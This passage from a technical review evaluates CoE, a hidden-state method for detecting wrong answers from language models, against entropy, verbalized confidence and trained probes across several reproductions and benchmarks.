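The authors' multilingual test used MGSM, which contains GSM8K problems in 11 languages. With Llama 3 8B, CoE did better than the competing scores in almost all of these languages, including Bengali, for which models have comparatively little training text. This is good evidence that the method does not depend on English, but weaker evidence that it works on new kinds of questions, since the problems are the same in every language.

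### Whether CoE is really cheaper

The authors' timing comparison lists 1.1 milliseconds per answer for CoE and 10.3 seconds for another method, apparently the computation of output probabilities. That would be almost as long as the model took to write the answer.

Most of that overhead is avoidable. The model already computes the logits to pick each token, and turning them into probabilities takes one exponential per vocabulary entry. For a 200-token answer and Llama 3's vocabulary of about 128,000 entries, that is roughly 26 million exponentials, which modern hardware can compute in well under a second. Software can compute the entropy during decoding and keep only a running total.

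CoE is faster than methods that sample several answers, since each extra answer takes about as long to generate as the first. P(True) falls between them in speed because it needs another pass through the model, but only to process the question and answer and produce one token.

### Comparison with trained detectors

The authors also compared CoE with two detectors that do require training. ITI (Inference-Time Intervention) uses probes trained on TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions. MIND uses a classifier trained on hallucinated text derived from Wikipedia. The AUROCs below, in percent, are for Llama 3 8B.

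| Method | TruthfulQA | GSM8K | MATH | TheoremQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ITI | 83.5 | 47.5 | 46.0 | 48.4 |
| MIND | 74.5 | 51.3 | 50.7 | 44.0 |
| CoE-R | 72.2 | 69.8 | 75.2 | 67.9 |
| CoE-C | 74.7 | 71.2 | 75.0 | 60.5 |

On TruthfulQA, MIND roughly matched CoE-C, and ITI scored almost nine points higher. On the two mathematics datasets, both trained detectors fell to about chance, while CoE stayed near 70% or above. This supports the authors' argument that a detector trained on factual errors may be useless for detecting calculation errors.

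Neither detector had seen labelled maths answers, so the comparison tests how well they transfer to an unfamiliar task. It does not show that CoE beats training in general. A company that could label a few hundred maths solutions would want to know how CoE compares with a probe trained on them.

### Verbalized confidence on newer models

P(True) has done much better in some recent tests. In *The Origins of Stochasticity*, Ou, Liang and colleagues (2026) tested it on Qwen3-4B, a model from 2025, which answered without written reasoning. P(True) reached an AUROC of 85.8% on TriviaQA, slightly above the best score based on output probabilities. It reached only 64.0% on GSM8K and 63.6% on the programming problems in HumanEval. With two small Llama 3.2 models, it was close to chance even on TriviaQA.

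Results depend on the setup as well as the age of the model. Phalod found that P(True) had an AUROC of 88.6% for Qwen2.5-7B, a 2024 model, on the science questions in ARC-Challenge, compared with 55.5% for the average log-probability of the chosen option's tokens. On TruthfulQA, P(True) fell to 66.7% for the same model and to 49.4% for a reasoning model distilled from DeepSeek-R1. For a smaller Qwen model, rewording the request raised the result from 54.8% to 62.0%.

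Asking a model to state its confidence as a number now gives a usable ranking of its answers in many cases. Del, Kängsepp and colleagues (2026), in *How Uncertainty Estimation Scales with Sampling in Reasoning Models*, tested three reasoning models from 2025. With one answer per question, stated confidence had an average AUROC of 71.3% on mathematics, 73.8% on other science and technical subjects, and 68.5% on the humanities, which included law and business, but only 57.4% on law alone. Averaging stated confidence over eight answers raised the mathematics figure to 81.4%, and combining stated confidence with agreement between just two answers raised it to 84.2%.

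Wang and Zhang (2026), who are not among CoE's authors, found similar values in *A Systematic Evaluation of Black-Box Uncertainty Estimation Methods for Large Language Models*. They tested Qwen3, DeepSeek-V3.2 and GPT-5-mini on three question-answering datasets. Four ways of asking for confidence averaged between 69.8% and 77.1% with one response, and between 79.0% and 82.5% with five. The best single-response method had the model divide its confidence among several candidate answers.

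These studies used other models and questions, so we can't tell from their figures whether stated confidence beats CoE. They do show that the P(True) results from 2024 are too weak a baseline for judging a new method today.

Some logit-based scores get worse when models reason at length. In *The Cost of Reasoning*, Welch, Konuk and Smith (2026) studied models that answer questions about images, using a ranking measure on which 0 is guessing and 1 is perfect. On visual maths problems, the entropy of the final answer's tokens scored 0.41 for a standard Qwen3-VL model and −0.06 for its reasoning-trained version. Once the reasoning has settled on a result, the tokens that state it are easy to predict, whether it is right or wrong. Agreement among ten sampled answers scored 0.35 for the standard model and 0.77 for the reasoning-trained one. The entropy score in the CoE experiments averages over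 the whole solution, so it may suffer less.

Stated confidence can rank answers well and still be far too high. In *Probability is Not Enough*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2026) measured the average gap between confidence and accuracy for eight Qwen and Gemma models on competition mathematics. The gap was 35 percentage points for stated confidence and 33 for an entropy-based score. In *ConfidenceBench* (2026), the most accurate of 15 frontier models was not the best calibrated. In *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong* (2026), models from six laboratories stated confidence above 80% for 72% of their wrong answers.

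*Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?* (2026) reports extreme overconfidence in a model that estimated its chance of settling each of 87 open conjectures in geometric analysis. The estimates averaged 62%, but the model solved only 10% of the conjectures. The estimates still had an AUROC of 71.4%.

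## What other groups found, and the limits of CoE as an error detector

Four other groups have since computed CoE's scores, or its two features, on new sets of answers. Each group was proposing a rival method, so none had a reason to look for conditions that suit CoE. CoE has no settings to tune, which makes an unfair test less likely, but the choice of models, questions and prompts can still favour the rival method.

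### A partial reproduction

Ding, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *D2HScore*, came closest to repeating the original experiments. They reused CoE's prompts, decoded greedily, and compared both CoE scores with five logit-based scores on GSM8K, TheoremQA, MMLU and Belebele. They tested three ordinary chat models and two reasoning models made by distilling DeepSeek-R1 into smaller Llama and Qwen models. The table shows average AUROCs, in percent, calculated from their results.

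| Model | CoE-R | CoE-C | Entropy | Energy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 60.7 | 53.6 | 49.7 | 50.5 |
| Qwen1.5-7B | 52.4 | 65.5 | 59.8 | 61.0 |
| Llama 3.1 8B (MMLU and Belebele only) | 72.5 | 68.8 | 60.5 | 73.9 |
| Distilled Llama 8B | 56.6 | 77.9 | 75.6 | 74.9 |
| Distilled Qwen 7B (GSM8K and TheoremQA only) | 59.7 | 59.0 | 57.4 | 47.8 |

CoE-C had a higher average than entropy on all five models. It beat entropy in 13 of the 16 combinations of model and dataset, and beat all five logit-based scores in 10 of them. This supports the original finding, though the lead is less consistent. Energy, which did poorly in the original experiments, beat both CoE scores on Llama 3.1 8B.

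CoE-R was the better of the two CoE scores on Llama 2 7B, where it beat every logit-based score on all four datasets. But on GSM8K with Qwen1.5-7B, its AUROC was only 43.1%, which is worse than chance. Wang and colleagues had also found it below 50% on mathematics with that model.

One of the two parts of the rival method, D2HScore, closely resembles CoE's magnitude feature. It measures the average distance between adjacent layers, but only for the tokens that receive the most attention from the answer's last token. It uses no angles and does not divide by the direct distance. On Belebele with Llama 2 7B, this part alone reached 71.6%, against 60.1% for CoE-R and 42.6% for CoE-C. On TheoremQA, Ding and colleagues found that keeping 40% or 50% of the tokens worked better than keeping all of them. CoE may therefore lose useful information by giving every token equal weight.

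### Results below entropy

Srey, Wu and colleagues (2026) found in *Learning Uncertainty from Sequential Internal Dispersion in Large Language Models* that entropy had a higher average AUROC over 12 datasets than both versions of CoE. On Llama 3.2 3B, the averages were 67.6% for entropy, 61.3% for CoE-C and 54.2% for CoE-R. On Llama 3.1 8B, they were 67.0%, 57.2% and 47.2%.

In five of the 12 datasets, the model has to judge whether a statement is true or false, a task that the original experiments did not include. With Llama 3.1 8B, entropy scored about 15 points higher than CoE-C on those five datasets and 6 points higher on the other seven.

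The MMLU results are probably unreliable. Almost every score, including those from most of the trained detectors, had an AUROC near 50%. Srey and colleagues also report the area under the precision-recall curve, which for a random ranking equals the share of wrong answers. Those values imply that roughly 70% of every model's MMLU answers were marked wrong. This is hard to believe for Qwen3-4B, since the same measure implies that it got only about 15% of the much harder MATH problems wrong. An error rate of 70% is close to the 75% expected from random guessing among four options, so the reference answers may not have matched the questions.

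Answer format explains part of the remaining gap. Srey and colleagues prompted the model to output only the final answer on TriviaQA and SciQ, two sets of factual questions. On the other datasets, they asked for reasoning first, as all of CoE's original prompts did. The next table averages their AUROCs separately for the two formats, excluding MMLU and the true/false questions.

| Model | Format | CoE-R | CoE-C | Entropy |
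|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | Answer only | 59.4 | 71.0 | 76.7 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | Step by step | 53.3 | 57.1 | 62.5 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Answer only | 35.0 | 67.4 | 78.0 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Step by step | 55.4 | 58.4 | 63.9 |
| Qwen3-4B | Answer only | 27.4 | 52.1 | 75.6 |
| Qwen3-4B | Step by step | 56.9 | 58.7 | 65.5 |
| Qwen3-14B | Answer only | 48.7 | 53.2 | 71.7 |
| Qwen3-14B | Step by step | 47.0 | 46.7 | 67.3 |

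The worst CoE-R results come from answers without reasoning. In a two-word answer, the average covers only a few tokens, so the particular words can dominate the path, including its starting point. Grading may also have contributed, because Srey and colleagues counted an answer in these two datasets as correct only if its word overlap with the reference (ROUGE-L) reached 0.7. If the reference is "Paris" and the model writes "The capital is Paris", the usual overlap score is 0.4, so a correct but wordy answer counts as wrong. Santilli and colleagues showed for other scores that this kind of grading can reward a method for measuring answer length.

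Format can't be the whole explanation, because entropy also led on the step-by-step questions with all four models. The mix of languages may have contributed, since Srey and colleagues combined MGSM problems in English, Bengali, Japanese and Thai into one test. If CoE's typical score differs between languages, ranking all the answers together partly sorts them by language. But CoE can also fail within a single language. When Ding and colleagues tested languages separately on Llama 2 7B, CoE-R scored 65.8% in French but only 49.2% in Japanese.

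Both methods also did worse with a newer model on MATH, a dataset from the original paper. With Llama 3.1 8B, CoE-C scored 70.9%, close to entropy's 71.2%. With Qwen3-4B, CoE-C fell to 42.5% and entropy to 54.5%. CoE's advantage on models from 2023 and 2024 may therefore not carry over to later ones.

### Reasoning models

Ding and colleagues got very uneven results with the distilled models they tested. On MMLU with the Llama version, CoE-C reached 92.7%, compared with 88.4% for maximum probability. On TheoremQA with the Qwen version, CoE-C reached only 51.1%, about the same as guessing.

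The high figures may simply reflect cut-off answers. Ding and colleagues limited every answer to 1,024 tokens, which is short for a reasoning model. Answers cut off at that limit count as wrong, and a user could easily recognize them by their length, without CoE or maximum probability. The figure for maximum probability also rose sharply on MMLU, from 52.9% on Llama 3.1 8B to 88.4% on the distilled Llama.

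In *Tracing the Traces*, Vilas, Yousefi and colleagues (2025) sampled five solutions per problem from three reasoning models of about 14 billion parameters, allowing more than 31,000 tokens per solution. The problems were graduate-level science questions (GPQA Diamond), competition mathematics (AIME 2025) and route planning (TSP). The researchers divided each chain of thought into blocks of 500 tokens, computed the magnitude and angle features for every block, and averaged over the blocks. They tested the two features separately rather than combining them into CoE-R or CoE-C. Each cell below gives the AUROC of the magnitude feature, then that of the angle feature. A value above 50% means that the feature is related to correctness in the direction CoE assumes.

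| Model | GPQA Diamond | AIME 2025 | TSP |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B | 60.6, 39.2 | 79.5, 68.5 | 44.9, 74.0 |
| Phi-4-reasoning-plus | 73.0, 66.3 | 62.5, 72.7 | 76.8, 73.3 |
| Qwen3-14B | 55.7, 50.9 | 29.5, 87.8 | 38.7, 72.7 |

The magnitude feature averaged 58%, with a standard deviation of 17 points, and the angle feature averaged 67%, with a standard deviation of 14 points. On the same 30 AIME problems, a larger magnitude was associated with correct solutions from the distilled model but with wrong ones from Qwen3-14B. The angle feature was more reliable, although for Qwen3-14B on TSP the paper also reports a correlation with the opposite sign, so one of those two figures must be wrong.

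The rival signals follow the hidden states over time instead of across layers. Net Change measures how far a layer's state moves from the first block to the last, divided by the number of blocks. Cumulative Change adds up the movements between successive blocks, and Aligned Change measures how well those movements point towards the final state. Their average AUROCs were between 71% and 74%. Entropy averaged only 44%, but Vilas and colleagues measured it on the token after "Final Answer:", when the reasoning is over.

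Part of the competing methods' advantage may come from solution length. Cumulative Change grows with every block, and Net Change divides by the number of blocks, so both tend to favour shorter solutions, which are more often correct. Vilas and colleagues compared their method with choosing the shortest of five solutions, but they did not report an AUROC for length alone.

*Beyond Scalars* tests two reasoning models and two ordinary ones on six datasets. The reasoning models could write up to 16,384 tokens, and the paper excluded unfinished answers, which removes the problem of cut-off answers. Averaged over all 24 model-dataset pairs, CoE reached 60.8% and entropy 54.7%. The paper does not name the CoE formula it used. CoE averaged 65.8% on one reasoning model, Qwen3-4B-Thinking, but only 58.6% on the other, a distilled Llama, so how well CoE works does not depend only on whether the model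 is a reasoning model.

### When the assumed direction is wrong

An AUROC well below 50% is still informative, because the ranking can be reversed. Srey and colleagues measured 27.2% for CoE-R on SciQ with Qwen3-4B. Reversing the ranking would give 72.8%, slightly better than entropy's 70.4%. But a user who followed the published formula would tend to send the better answers to a reviewer and accept the worse ones.

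The score's direction can differ between tasks even for the same model. With Llama 3.1 8B, CoE-R reached 66.1% on MGSM but only 32.3% on SciQ. Someone who checked the direction on maths problems could therefore still misread the score on factual questions.

Checking the score's direction requires labelled answers, though not many if the reversal is severe. With $n$ correct and $n$ wrong answers, the AUROC of a useless score has a standard error of about $1/\sqrt{6n}$, or 5.8 percentage points when $n = 50$. A hundred labelled answers would therefore be enough to detect an AUROC of 30%, but hardly enough to distinguish one of 57% from guessing. Finding out whether a weak score works at all would take several hundred labels for each kind of question.

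### What a user could do with labels

When labels are available, methods that learn from them are an alternative to CoE's fixed formulas, CoE-R and CoE-C. Srey and colleagues trained a logistic regression on the magnitude and angle features, using labels to set the sign and weight of each. Its AUROC was consistently higher than that of the fixed formulas, so CoE's features can be useful even where the formulas are not.

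They also plotted two pairs of answers. In each pair, one answer was correct and the other wrong, and the two had identical CoE-C scores but visibly different paths. Any method that reduces a path to one number will produce such pairs, so the plots alone are weak evidence against CoE. Stronger evidence comes from probes that use more of the hidden state. In *Beyond Scalars*, a linear probe on the final token averaged 71.3%, about 10 points above CoE. On MATH, the probe averaged 72.5% and CoE 61.5%. This probe had trained on the same kind of questions it was tested on, and the original paper did not compare CoE with such a probe.

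TRACED, the method that *Beyond Scalars* proposes, averaged 74.2%. It also learns from labelled answers. It looks for directions in which hidden states move differently during correct and wrong reasoning, then measures how far the state travels along them and how sharply it turns. Its performance levelled off at about 400 labelled examples. Srey and colleagues' trained detector, SIVR, gave results they considered satisfactory with only 128.

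Trained detectors can fail on data unlike their training data, a weakness CoE was meant to avoid. When Srey and colleagues trained a detector on one dataset and tested it on another, the version that used full hidden states lost 21.7 points on average and ended at 49.4%, no better than guessing. A version that used three numbers per token (two measures of how widely the states spread across layers, plus entropy) fell to 60.6%. CoE might therefore beat a trained detector on a new kind of question, but neither would be safe to use without a check.

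Choosing a threshold also requires labels. Vilas and colleagues set aside 30% of their data to choose thresholds for their signals, which otherwise need no training. If about 75% of the answers a user accepts are correct, estimating that share to within 5 percentage points takes roughly 300 labelled answers.

Turning the CoE score into a probability requires fitting a curve that maps each score to the share of past answers with that score that were correct. The curve may become inaccurate when the model, the prompt or the mix of questions changes. Entropy and other logit-based scores have the same problem, so this is not a reason to prefer them over CoE.

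### Hard questions or wrong answers

Question difficulty alone can produce a good AUROC. Suppose a test has equal numbers of easy and hard questions, and the model gets 80% of the easy ones and 40% of the hard ones right. Scoring every answer to an easy question 1 and every answer to a hard one 0 gives an AUROC of about 71%. That is higher than most of the CoE results above, although the score depends only on the question's difficulty.

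Two papers give some reason to suspect that this affects CoE. Masoomi (2026), in *Geometric Signatures of Reasoning*, reports that the shape of a reasoning model's internal path reflects both the difficulty of the task and the quality of the solution. Signs of correctness also carried over between questions of different difficulty, which suggests that the paths reflect more than difficulty. *The Geometry of Reasoning* presents GeoR, a score for reasoning models that is based on how hidden states change across layers and corrects for the difficulty of the question. In tests on eight reasoning models and seven benchmarks, the paper reports better results than earlier methods. Neither paper shows how much of CoE's AUROC comes from difficulty.

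A direct test would be to sample several answers to each question and compare right and wrong answers only within the same question. Vilas and colleagues had suitable data, with five solutions per problem, but they calculated the AUROCs for the layer features across all the problems together.

A score that only detects hard questions can help a company choose which answers to send to a reviewer. The same score would be useless for choosing the best of five answers to one question, because it would rate all five the same.

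### Access to hidden states and other uses

Customers of most leading commercial models can't compute CoE directly because they don't have access to the models' hidden states. They could pass a commercial model's answer through an open model and compute CoE from the open model's hidden states, but the score would then describe how the open model processes the text. The experiments on CoE do not show whether such a score would predict the commercial model's errors.

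*CoRE* (2025) adapts CoE to stop a reasoning model early, rather than to score its finished answer. It applies magnitude and angle measures to the changes in hidden states from one reasoning step to the next. It then looks for nearly repeating patterns, which can mean that the model is reasoning without making progress. This method does not assume that more movement across layers means a better answer.

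Xing and colleagues compute a CoE-style score from the key-value cache, the vectors a model already keeps for attention, so they don't have to store hidden states. Their formula treats angles differently from the original CoE-C, so their results aren't evidence about CoE-C.
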